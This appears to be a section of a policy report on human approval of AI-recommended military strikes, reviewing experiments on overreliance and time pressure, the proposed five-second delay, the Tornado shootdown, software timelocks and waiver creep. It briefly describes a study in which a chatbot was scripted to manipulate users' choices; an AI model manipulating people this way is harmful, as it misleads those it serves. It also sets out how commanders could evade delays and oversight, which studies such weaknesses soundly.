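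Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tried to separate the effect of waiting from the effect of thinking. Their 398 participants wrote a short essay on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group had no chatbot, and another could ask a chatbot to write text from the start. In an "engagement" group, the chatbot would only coach the writer until the draft contained a position and a supporting argument, after which it could also write text. In a "matched-delay" group, it could write text after the same number of minutes as for someone in the engagement group, whatever the writer had done by then. Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages against the sources without AI help. Four of the passages misreported the evidence or drew conclusions that it did not support.

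The engagement group sent more prompts than the matched-delay group (7.7 on average against 5.4) and finished judging the passages sooner (17.4 minutes against 20.3). Its members also did better per minute at naming the type of error in passages they had recognized as flawed. But they did not judge the passages more accurately, and overall accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. The engagement group detected and correctly diagnosed 44.2% of the flawed passages, against 44.7% for the matched-delay group. An approver with similar results would save about three minutes but catch no more errors.

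The comparison between these two groups is weaker than a randomized one because Su and colleagues recruited everyone in the matched-delay group separately, after the other groups had finished. Any difference may therefore reflect who signed up. A timer fault also kept the writing function locked for 14 of the 94 people in the matched-delay group. The planned comparisons did not include matched delay against immediate access, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether waiting is better than not waiting. The raw figures lean towards waiting, with people given immediate access diagnosing 38.3% of the flawed passages, but the researchers did not test the difference.

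According to the activity logs, the function unlocked for 60 people in the matched-delay group. By then, only 22 of them had written a position and a supporting argument, and 16 had written nothing. Some of the 16 may have been reading the sources, but a timer can't distinguish them from people checking their phones. Software that enforces a delay on an approver would have the same problem.

Requiring active engagement does not always work either. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to steer them towards particular choices. Without any protection, participants followed the steered recommendations 71.7% of the time. When separate software warned them as the manipulation happened, the figure fell to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written response, it was 63.0%, which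 did not differ significantly from either of the other figures. Groups of about 30 people are too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm from requiring a response. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message, so the plain warning changed people's choices without making them noticeably better at recognizing manipulation.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. They failed most clearly among people low in need for cognition. The one-sentence summary is weak evidence because it does not give the size of the effects or say whether the participants were clinicians. But the task is closer to targeting than judgments about food are. Estimating whether a patient will become violent and judging whether a stranger belongs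 to an armed group both require drawing an uncertain conclusion about a person from indirect signs.

The difference between the two tasks may explain the different results. Five studies with 731 participants, summarized by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Anyone who pauses over a photograph of a meal can see the potatoes that the AI missed. Someone who pauses over a risk score may have no evidence that would settle the question, in which case thinking harder only makes the guess more elaborate.

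### When time runs short

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 participants to play city councillors deciding whether to accept a settlement from a company that had contaminated the town's water. Participants received seven documents, some of them untrustworthy or irrelevant, and had to justify their decision in an essay. Half had 10 minutes and half had 30. Depending on their group, they could use a chatbot running OpenAI's now outdated GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the final third, all of it, or none of it. Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments about their reliability, and lost points for errors and fabrications.

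| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes wrote better essays if they had the chatbot from the start, while people given 30 minutes wrote better essays if they started alone. Zhi and colleagues call this a reversal. The statistics support their general claim that the best time for AI help depends on how much time people have, but they support the individual comparisons less well. With 10 minutes, the groups with early or continuous access scored significantly higher than the group with late access, but not significantly higher than the group with no chatbot. With 30 minutes, essay scores did not differ significantly between any of the four groups. So starting alone hurt most clearly when people got the chatbot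 only in the last three minutes or so, too late for many of them to use it, and the advantage of starting alone with 30 minutes is only a trend.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying a set of logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Participants saw its recommendation either before answering or after giving their own first answer. To create pressure, the researchers displayed a countdown for the whole session and a 60-second timer for each alien, which turned orange and then red but did not stop anyone from continuing.

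In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four short shifts, with timers on in alternate shifts. Overreliance on a recommendation shown first was 51% without time pressure and 56% with it, which was not a significant rise. But after working with the timers on, participants kept up much the same pace when they were off. Officers who learn to approve targets quickly during a crisis might likewise keep doing so afterward, and a mandatory delay would then have to overcome that habit.

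The second experiment avoided this carry-over by giving each of 316 people either timers throughout or none. Under time pressure, overreliance rose from 41% to 59% among people who saw the recommendation first, but only from 36% to 44% among those who decided first. Deciding first therefore cut overreliance under pressure by 15 points and added 14 seconds per question (55 seconds against 41). Without pressure, it made no significant difference. Swaroop and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar logic puzzles make people think analytically anyway, so deciding first would add little.

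Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between seeing the AI's advice first and deciding first. Under time pressure, participants scored 51% without the AI and about 75% with either arrangement, so withholding advice from people in a hurry can cause many more errors than it prevents. Swaroop and colleagues also looked at the half of participants who relied on the AI most. On hard questions under time pressure, these people scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they decided first. The other half did about equally well either way. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests requiring an independent first judgment from approvers whose records show that they accept nearly everything, instead of slowing everyone down.

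Less time does not always make people rely more on AI. Swaroop and colleagues report that Cao and colleagues separately shortened the two stages of a decide-first design, in which people answer a problem before seeing the AI's advice and then reconsider. Less time before the first answer did not consistently make people rely more on the AI, and less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less.

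This is not clear support for fast approval, because it probably means that hurried people stay with whichever answer came first, whether the machine's or their own. One result doesn't fully fit this explanation. Swaroop and colleagues found that reliance on wrong advice rose slightly under time pressure even when people decided first, though the study put pressure on both stages at once. Lower reliance is also not the same as better judgment, since it includes rejecting good advice.

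In the West Point experiment, cadets mostly resisted wrong advice despite having only seconds, but they too gave their own answer first, which may account for part of their resistance. By contrast, the officer who described spending 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked began with the machine's answer.

### A pause after the recommendation

In military approvals, as with Lavender, software or staff usually produce a proposal, and the approver reads it before any mandatory delay postpones the action. The forcing designs tested in the laboratory mostly delayed the advice instead.

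The 30-minute groups in Zhi and colleagues' experiment give the best indication of how much the timing of help matters. Some people had the chatbot for the first 10 minutes and others for the last 10, and both groups worked alone for the other 20. Those who began alone scored 5.77, and those who began with the chatbot scored 4.51. Compared with the 10-minute groups, the extra time added 3.9 points for people who began alone but only 0.7 for people who began with the chatbot. Those who began with the chatbot also added hardly any arguments beyond the ones it had given them. They seem to have spent the 20 minutes after their access ended working within its framing.

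Extra time may help little when people start from the machine's answer. The difference between 5.77 and 4.51 was not statistically significant on its own, so it is a reason to doubt the value of delays that come after a proposal, but not proof. Two other findings from the same experiment support this doubt. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout remembered the main idea of about two of the seven documents, while people without it remembered three. They were also worse at telling which documents to trust, with 34% right against 44%. An approver who knows the source material only through the system's summary is poorly prepared to use a delay of any length.

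Swaroop and colleagues summarize earlier studies that reached conflicting results. Rastogi and colleagues found that people with more time for a task relied less on the AI's recommendation and more on their own knowledge, which is what a delay is supposed to achieve. But Levy and colleagues found that people annotating clinical material spent longer on the cases where the AI was wrong and still did worse on them. Perhaps they sensed a problem but could not identify it. If so, more time would not have helped much, but another source of information might have.

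A chatbot can also be useful at the end of a task. Among participants given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot only in the final third made as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight of them had at first argued only against the settlement, and during the final third they added about two arguments each in its favour. An approver could follow the same order by writing down a provisional judgment before seeing the software's case for the opposite one. This would require giving officials the evidence before the recommendation, which most would find inconvenient.

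Participants in each group rated their own critical thinking about the same, although their essays and what they remembered differed. Asking officials whether a delay made them feel better informed would therefore be a poor way to test whether it worked.

### From crowd workers to commanders

In the best experiments on lay volunteers, researchers randomly assign who waits, know the right answer, and can count both the bad advice people accept and the good advice they refuse. Armed forces can seldom do any of this with real strikes. The weaknesses of human attention that these experiments expose are probably not unique to crowd workers. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that experts making critical decisions also rely on rules of thumb.

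But the stakes could change the result in either direction. Someone paid a flat fee for a 15-minute task has reason to hurry, whereas an officer who knows that people will die may think hard without any forcing step. The officer may also have a commander pressing for approvals, however, which these volunteers, the cadets and the Israeli personnel did not. Swaroop and colleagues mention earlier work in which experts behaved much like crowd workers, and say nobody knows whether this holds under time pressure. They also report a finding that experts who have worked out their own answer may pay less attention to the advice that follows. A senior officer who decides first might therefore stick to that answer even when the machine is right.

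Participants in every task could also reach an answer unaided, because they had the photograph, the rules or the seven documents in front of them. An approver often can't, so the decide-first result would carry over only to a headquarters that shows approvers the underlying intelligence.

The sessions also lasted about an hour or less, so no participant went through fifty waits in a night shift. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people respond less and less to repeated warnings, although varying how a warning looks slows the decline. A forcing step that works on the first day could well become something people click through out of habit.

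The experiments may understate the value of long delays, though. Their delays lasted from 30 seconds to about 20 minutes, and participants could not get more information, so extra time only let them think about what they already had. During a delay of several hours, an official could ask for another drone pass, telephone someone who knows the neighbourhood, or find out what "class 7" means. The value of a long delay depends on how often officials would seek such information, which experiments on crowd workers can't show.

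## How long should a mandatory delay be, and how can it be enforced?

A mandatory delay should last long enough for someone to make a specific check, so the right length depends on the order. The best-known American proposal is five seconds, which might let an operator notice that something looks wrong but is too short to find out what a strike would do. Software can enforce a delay of any length, but it can't make anybody read the order, and commanders can gradually weaken the rule by making exceptions.

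### The five-second proposal

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, asked Congress to require by law at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack, so that a person could look at the recommendation and stop the attack. The armed services could require longer waits, for instance where many civilians live nearby.

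The minimum would not cover systems that have to react faster than a person can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives as examples Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds, and C-RAM systems, which shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. The group modelled this requirement on the notifications Congress already receives about covert action and cyber operations.

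The strongest argument for the proposed five-second legal minimum is that it would make human approval the default, so anyone who wanted a weapon to fire without that approval would have to justify the exception. The same argument would support a minimum of three seconds or thirty.

An officer can very easily comply with a five-second delay without giving informed approval. The Israeli officer who described spending about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names took four times that long. *Minutes to Seconds* itself opens with a fictional naval officer who sees a 94% confidence score and has no time to ask what lies behind the other 6%, and five more seconds would not be enough for her to ask.

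Congress does not appear to have taken the idea up. In June the heads of three advocacy groups, Carson, Steinhauser and Beall (2026), in *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons*, urged the armed services committees to keep humans in control of lethal decisions through the annual defence bill. Brad Carson, who signed first, is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. The bills that followed mostly concern who decides, not how long they take:

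- The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which three House members from both parties introduced on 17 July, would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses. Missile defence would be exempt, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The Pentagon would also have to identify the commanders responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending such force, as Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) explains.
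- Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would give a human commander the final say and require detailed records of how the military selected its targets, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*.
- The Senate committee's draft of the defence bill would set up a repository of system failures and near misses and would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

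One House provision might slow approvals more than a five-second delay would. For five years after the act took effect, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. The delay would last as long as an analyst needed to find such a source, and the approver would get new evidence. But the word "or" in the bill's main requirement weakens it, since a force could claim to have provided "oversight" without anyone having approved the strike.

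### Where the number comes from

Americans for Responsible Innovation derives a five-second delay from research on drivers and soldiers. According to the group, people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation and gain little more after about seven. It also cites combat research in which a delay of about ten seconds made identification worse.

The driving figures rest mainly on an experiment in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) on how long drivers need to understand the traffic around them when an automated car hands back control. The 34 participants watched animated videos of a three-lane road, lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each video, they placed cars on a map to show where the traffic had been, and marked each car as faster or slower than their own.

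People counted the cars about as well after 7 seconds as after 20, and located them about as well after 12 seconds as after 20. Their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds, probably because a viewer has to find a car before tracking it. So "diminishing returns after seven seconds" is true of counting cars but not of judging their speed. Lu and colleagues did not test five seconds.

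They concede that their experiment mostly measured perception. They use the psychologist Mica Endsley's model, in which situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Participants didn't have to work out which cars mattered or decide what to do. In a driving simulator, drivers needed at least eight seconds' warning to anticipate hidden hazards as well as drivers who had been in control throughout, according to *Minimum time situation awareness scenarios involving transfer control automated driving*. Anticipating hazards is closer to an operator's task, and it required more than five seconds.

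The ten-second ceiling has a different problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation takes it from a Canadian defence study, *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011). By the group's own description, the study found that soldiers identified targets less well when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. This shows the harm of acting on old information, not of taking time to think. An operator whose screen keeps updating can wait ten seconds without the information getting any older. The finding therefore supports refreshing the data at the end of a delay, but it gives little reason to keep the delay short.

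The group's paper also claims that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot take in a recommendation and override it. If that is true, the paper's own figure of five seconds is too short. The group replies, reasonably, that five seconds is only the minimum that makes judgment possible, and that operators also need training, a usable interface and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

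Even an operator with perfect situation awareness would not know whether a strike was lawful. A commander has to judge whether the target is a military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That requires knowing who lives in a targeted building, how old the intelligence is and what destroying the target would achieve. Little of this is visible on a radar screen, so somebody has to gather those facts before any countdown starts.

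### The Tornado shot down over Kuwait

Americans for Responsible Innovation illustrates the need for a minimum delay with the British Tornado that a US Patriot battery shot down in 2003. It says the battery hit the aircraft less than ten seconds after detecting it. The official British findings, which give the Patriot crew about a minute to decide, suggest a different lesson.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, the aircraft, the second of a pair, was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. They sent the coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, and their missile killed both airmen.

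The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The programmed description of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to fit missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado matched it. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have used a second, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace.

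The board also criticized the crew's training, which had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system" but had taught them little about false alarms. Ivor Caplin, the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, listed several causes and said no single one was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The American investigation found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent. Nobody was disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

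Americans for Responsible Innovation attributes the ten-second figure to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), but John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns afterwards, doesn't give that figure in his narrative of them. The board's figure of one minute is better evidence because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. One minute is twelve times the proposed five-second minimum, so the rule would probably have changed nothing.

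A longer wait might well have saved the aircraft, though. The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. That would have required no further thought from anyone. But the crew believed a missile was heading for them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them.

Another difficulty is that the proposal excludes systems that intercept incoming munitions, and the Patriot crew mistakenly believed they were intercepting one. The House bill's exemption for missile defence has the same weakness. A rule that lifts the delay whenever the system identifies a missile gives no protection when the identification is wrong.

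After the Tornado shootdown, commanders introduced a kind of delay by having Patriot units keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, they apparently wanted a "second look". Days later the radar showed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference. The officer coordinating the batteries ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Its missile found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F-18.

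The extra step failed because ending the delay also fired the weapon. A safe delay needs a separate command to fire once the wait is over. The Air Force then went to the other extreme and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this took them out of the fight, since there is often no time to request authorization when a ballistic missile is on its way.

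A delay at the console could not have fixed the broad missile description either. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military accidents, traces the Patriot shootdowns partly to a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software.

### Matching the delay to the check

The delay before a planned strike should depend on what the approver could learn by waiting and how long that would take. Suppose that 5 of 100 proposed strikes on buildings rest on a mistake, and that a new drone pass would reveal 4 of the 5. The pass takes two hours, during which the targets of 19 of the 95 sound strikes move away. The delay therefore prevents 4 wrong strikes and loses 19 sound ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong strike is at least about five times as bad as losing a sound one. Some of the lost targets will be found again, which lowers that threshold.

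If nobody orders the drone pass, a delay of the same two hours still loses the same 19 targets and prevents almost nothing. A rule should therefore base the delay on how long the check takes, such as two hours for a new drone pass or a day for an analyst to look for a clinic next door. If officials complete the check early, there may be no reason to wait longer, but a minimum still has some value when they claim to have finished in four minutes.

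Officials' own impressions of whether they had enough time would not help much in setting the length of the delay, since people in the driving experiment who felt they had too little time did not place the cars noticeably worse than the others.

### How a timelock works

A timelock is a mandatory delay enforced by software, during which people can inspect a queued action and cancel it. Programmers developed timelocks for cryptocurrency projects, where a single malicious change to the code can empty everyone's accounts within seconds. Applied to a military order, a timelock would work in six steps:

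1. **Queue the order.** An authorized official submits the exact text. The software computes its fingerprint, as it would for a digital signature, and stores it.
2. **Start the clock.** The software records the time and calculates the earliest moment at which anyone may carry out the order.
3. **Publish the content.** Everyone with a duty to review the order receives the full text, not just a number and a notification.
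4. **Allow cancellation.** Until the clock runs out, a person with the right key can delete the order from the queue.
5. **Open the execution window.** Someone must now give a separate command to execute. The software computes the fingerprint again and refuses if it does not match, if the time is too early or if someone has cancelled the order.
6. **Close the window.** An order that nobody has executed by a set time lapses, and officials who still want it have to queue it again.

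Compound, a cryptocurrency lending service, built an influential early timelock. It accepts delays of 2 to 30 days, and an action expires if it is not carried out within 14 days after the delay ends. A military order would have to expire much sooner, because an order that was sound on Monday may be unlawful on Wednesday if families have moved into the target building.

Any edit to the order must restart the clock. Otherwise an official could queue a strike on an empty depot, wait for the reviewers to approve it, and swap in the coordinates of an apartment block in the last minute, so that nobody had a full day to review the real order. The rule is easy to enforce because an edited order has a new fingerprint, which is not in the queue, so the order has to start from the beginning. The rule should cover even small corrections, which officials will be tempted to exempt, because software can't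 distinguish a harmless correction from a dangerous one, and changing a single digit can move a strike to another street.

But the fingerprint covers only the order's text. In the earlier example, the order described its target as "class 7". If someone adds buses to the definition of class 7 after the order enters the queue, the text stays the same and the clock keeps running. So the fingerprint also has to cover whatever the order refers to, such as the target list, the definitions and the version of the targeting software.

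Military orders raise problems that cryptocurrency projects mostly avoid. Anybody can inspect a public blockchain, but only a few people with clearance could see a queued strike, so more problems will go unnoticed. The software must also control the only route to the weapon, because a timelock cannot delay a strike if a commander can telephone the crew and tell them to fire.

### The Beanstalk theft

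Beanstalk was a cryptocurrency project whose users voted on changes to its code, and its rules imposed a one-day delay even on emergency proposals. In April 2022 an attacker deposited enough of its tokens to submit a proposal to transfer the project's funds. The proposal was open to inspection throughout the delay, but nobody stopped it.

The attacker then used a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction, to acquire votes. According to *Explained*, an analysis by the security firm Halborn, this gave the attacker 79% of the votes, more than the two-thirds required. The attacker approved the proposal alone, received the money and repaid the loan. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the total loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million.

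The delay gave people a chance to read the proposal, but nobody was assigned to read it. A similar failure could happen at a headquarters if five officials each assume that another has opened the file. Each order should have a named reader, and the timelock should keep the execution window closed until that person has recorded a finding. This can't guarantee careful reading, but it does identify who was responsible for it.

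Inattention was only part of the failure. A reader who spotted the danger would also have needed a way to stop the proposal, and the attacker could outvote everybody else. The delay also came too early, because the whole day passed before the decisive vote and the transfer followed immediately. With a second delay after the vote, the loan would have come due before any money moved. A military timelock should likewise restart its clock at the last required signature, so that people who refused to sign have time to object after learning that the order has passed.

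### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have more experience than armed forces in pausing systems that run at machine speed. Since the crash of October 1987, US markets have used circuit breakers, which halt all trading when prices fall by a set amount. Today a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, which gives traders time to absorb the news and switch off faulty software.

China introduced its own version on 1 January 2016. If an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if the move reached 7%, the market closed for the day. The index fell through both levels on the first trading day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. After the 15-minute halt that morning, prices fell from the first level to the second within a few minutes. The regulator suspended the system from 8 January, after four trading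 days.

Economists call the likely cause a magnet effect. When traders expect a halt, those who want to sell rush to do so before it starts, and their selling brings the halt closer. In a 1994 theoretical paper, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed how this could happen. China's design made it worse, because after the first halt a further fall of only two percentage points would stop people selling until the next day. But the market was already falling, so this one failure isn't enough to tell how much of the selling the rule caused.

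Research elsewhere is mixed. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz studied the New York Stock Exchange's halt of October 1997 and found signs that traders sped up as it approached. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four American halts of March 2020 and concluded in 2021 that they had calmed the market without doing harm, though the exchanges were partly judging their own rules. In *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (1994), Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin compared halts in individual stocks with similar periods without a halt, and found that prices were 50 to 115% more volatile on the first full trading day after a halt. Their comparison can only partly account for the big news that tends to prompt a halt. Even so, this evidence makes it hard to argue that a pause reliably calms people.

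The magnet effect suggests that armed forces might try to evade a delay triggered by a threshold. If the delay applied only to strikes expected to kill more than ten civilians, staff would have a reason to lower their estimates or split one strike into two. If it began only after a certain number of strikes in a day, commanders might rush to launch before reaching it. A delay covering every planned strike on a building would remove both incentives.

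Unlike a trading halt, which binds buyers and sellers alike, a mandatory delay would not bind the enemy. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that even five seconds would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that fire at machine speed. That worry is serious for ships and aircraft shooting at each other, but much weaker for a planned strike on a house.

### Slow to start, instant to stop

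A mandatory delay can be asymmetric, so that starting an attack requires the full set of signatures and the full wait, while any one authorized person can stop it at once. The rules differ because officials can reschedule a strike that was cancelled by mistake but cannot undo one that was launched by mistake.

An instant stop would let either of two officials who understood an order and rejected it block that order, which they could not do even together under the three-of-five rule. But one careless or disloyal official could also obstruct sound orders, and an enemy who stole a single key could cancel every order in the queue. A force could limit the damage by recording who cancelled each order and why, and by withdrawing any key that someone seems to be misusing. Restarting a cancelled order must count as a new start, with the full delay running again, or the official who stopped it gains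 only a few minutes.

Stopping also has to be physically possible. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, but a crew can't recall an armed drone that has lost its radio link. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this loss of contact both the strongest military case for autonomy and the case with the highest risk of unintended attacks. If nobody can stop a weapon after launch, the whole delay has to come before launch.

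An instant stop suits attacks better than defence, because stopping a defence can be dangerous. Switching off the air defences above a field hospital, for example, could kill more people than leaving them on.

The same asymmetry could apply to the rules under which officers approve strikes. In Gaza, commanders reportedly removed a daily limit on civilian deaths within days of setting it. Under an asymmetric rule, a commander could tighten such a limit immediately, but any loosening would have to wait, perhaps for 72 hours, while a lawyer and a critic examined it. Waiting does less harm here than it does with a single target, which may drive away, and the decision covers thousands of strikes.

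### How waivers become routine

Any mandatory delay needs an exception for emergencies. A president who has been warned of incoming nuclear missiles has only minutes to decide, and a platoon under fire may have less. But the commander who wants a strike can usually also declare it urgent. Someone who refuses to waive the delay may be blamed for a lost target, whereas granting a waiver rarely has visible consequences. After a few dozen waivers without a known disaster, staff start to plan on getting them.

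The loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows how repeated waivers can undermine a mandatory hold. In 1985, after finding serious erosion in the seals of the booster rockets, NASA managers imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had dealt with the problem. The booster project's manager then waived it for six flights in a row. Challenger broke up on the next flight, in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The presidential commission found that the senior officials who approved the launch had known about neither the constraint nor the waivers. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes the process as the "normalization of deviance", in which each flight that returned safely made the erosion look more acceptable.

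Americans for Responsible Innovation relies on notifying Congress to prevent this. Notification may work for covert action, which is comparatively rare. In a campaign of thousands of strikes, Congress could receive more notices than its staff could read, and would probably receive them after the strikes. Much like Beanstalk's users, Congress would then have full access to the information but no one assigned to look at it.

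Waivers would be harder to overuse if only someone outside the unit that wants the strike could grant them, and if each covered one order and expired within hours. A waiver could also postpone the review instead of cancelling it. A reviewer would then examine the order within a day of the strike and report any error to whoever granted the waiver.

Armed forces should also report, at least to their overseers, the share of orders that skip the delay. If 3% of planned strikes use a waiver, the exception is probably working as intended. If 40% do, either the delay is too long for that kind of target or commanders are evading it, and the waivers should stop until the cause is known.

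## Do assigned critics improve decisions in experiments?

A delay helps only if the approver learns something during it, and assigning a critic is one way to help them do so. In most experiments, groups with an assigned critic produced better plans than groups that only sought agreement. But people who really disagreed helped more than people playing a role, and in one experiment a role-played critic mostly prompted participants to defend their first opinion. AI critics have shown promise in a few recent experiments, though it is rarely clear how much the criticism itself contributed.

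### Three ways to run the meeting

Management researchers have long compared three procedures for group decisions. Tung and Quaddus (2001), in *Conflict Management in Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus-Based Decision Making Approaches*, describe a typical session of each:

- **Consensus.** Everyone works through the problem together, shares what they know and looks for a solution that all can accept, often with a facilitator's help.
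- **Devil's advocacy.** One subgroup writes down its assumptions and a plan. The other stays out of the planning, then looks for faults in the result. The planners revise, and the exchange continues until both sides accept the plan.
- **Dialectical inquiry.** One subgroup writes a plan with its assumptions. The other starts from opposed assumptions and works out a different plan. After a long debate, the whole group agrees on a final set of assumptions and a plan.

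Suppose a staff believes a warehouse stores rockets and plans to bomb it. A devil's advocate would ask how old the photographs are and who works there during the day. In dialectical inquiry, the second subgroup would have to assume the warehouse stores food and work out what the commander should do, which might be to watch it for another week.

Dialectical inquiry gives the commander an alternative plan as well as objections, but someone has to argue for the alternative in earnest. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, doubted that companies could find people willing to contradict a plan completely. They suggested having each side argue for the other's plan, which might make the debate less partisan.

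In these procedures, the people who hear the criticism also wrote the plan. An approver usually receives a finished plan from someone else, and so has less pride invested in it, which should help, but also knows less about it and may not notice when the planners answer a good objection poorly.

### Better plans that people like less

In the best-known comparison, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) had groups analyse a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. Judges rated the groups' recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Both conflict procedures scored higher than consensus on both measures, and dialectical inquiry drew out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together. In *Experiential Effects of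 Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) found that fast-rising middle managers also made better decisions with the conflict procedures but accepted those decisions less.

A possible explanation is that open conflict makes better use of what each member can contribute. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups using the conflict procedures did significantly better than that average, but consensus groups did not. If the same holds for approvers, five officials who talk until they agree may do little better than one typical official working alone.

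Later studies mostly support having a critic but differ on which kind. In a 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Much of this research compared critics with an "expert-based" approach, which Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe as involving no conflict. The comparison is useful for military approvals because an official often receives a single recommendation from staff or software. In Valacich and Schwenk's experiment, groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose better recommendations than groups using dialectical inquiry or the expert-based approach, according to Tung and Quaddus.

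Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, also found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, contrary to the 1986 result. Their devil's-advocacy groups took longer to write their plans, however. Tung and Quaddus, with 37 groups of about five people, found both procedures better than consensus but got mixed results when comparing the two. An armed force could therefore reasonably choose between them on practical grounds, such as whether it has enough staff to write a second plan.

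The kind of task matters too. According to Tung and Quaddus, Murrell and colleagues found in 1993 that high-conflict procedures helped when a group could succeed if any one member found the answer. The procedures hurt performance when the result was the sum of everyone's efforts, and made no difference when it depended on the weakest member. Searching an order for a fatal flaw is a task of the first kind, as long as the person who finds the flaw can stop the order or persuade the others.

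*Decision-Making Exercises (A), (B), and (C)* (Roberto, 2001), a classroom guide, recommends the conflict procedures for ill-defined problems and consensus for routine ones, because consensus is faster and builds commitment. This advice is sensible for a business but risky for targeting, because software that produces a hundred recommendations a day in the same format makes each one look routine, including a recommendation to strike a target beside a clinic.

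Not every experiment found that people dislike conflict. Chanin and Simko repeated the 1986 design with a computerized business game instead of a written case, using 16 groups of four students and 8 groups of four managers. Participants were more satisfied with both conflict procedures than with consensus, and found the debates "exhilarating". But only two groups of managers used each procedure. The researchers also measured planning quality by how much the groups invested in factories and research, and higher investment does not necessarily mean a better decision.

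Most of the evidence comes from judges' ratings, which show that a plan looks better argued but not whether it would have worked. The ratings also can't show whether a critic makes a group better at telling good plans from bad ones or only warier of all plans.

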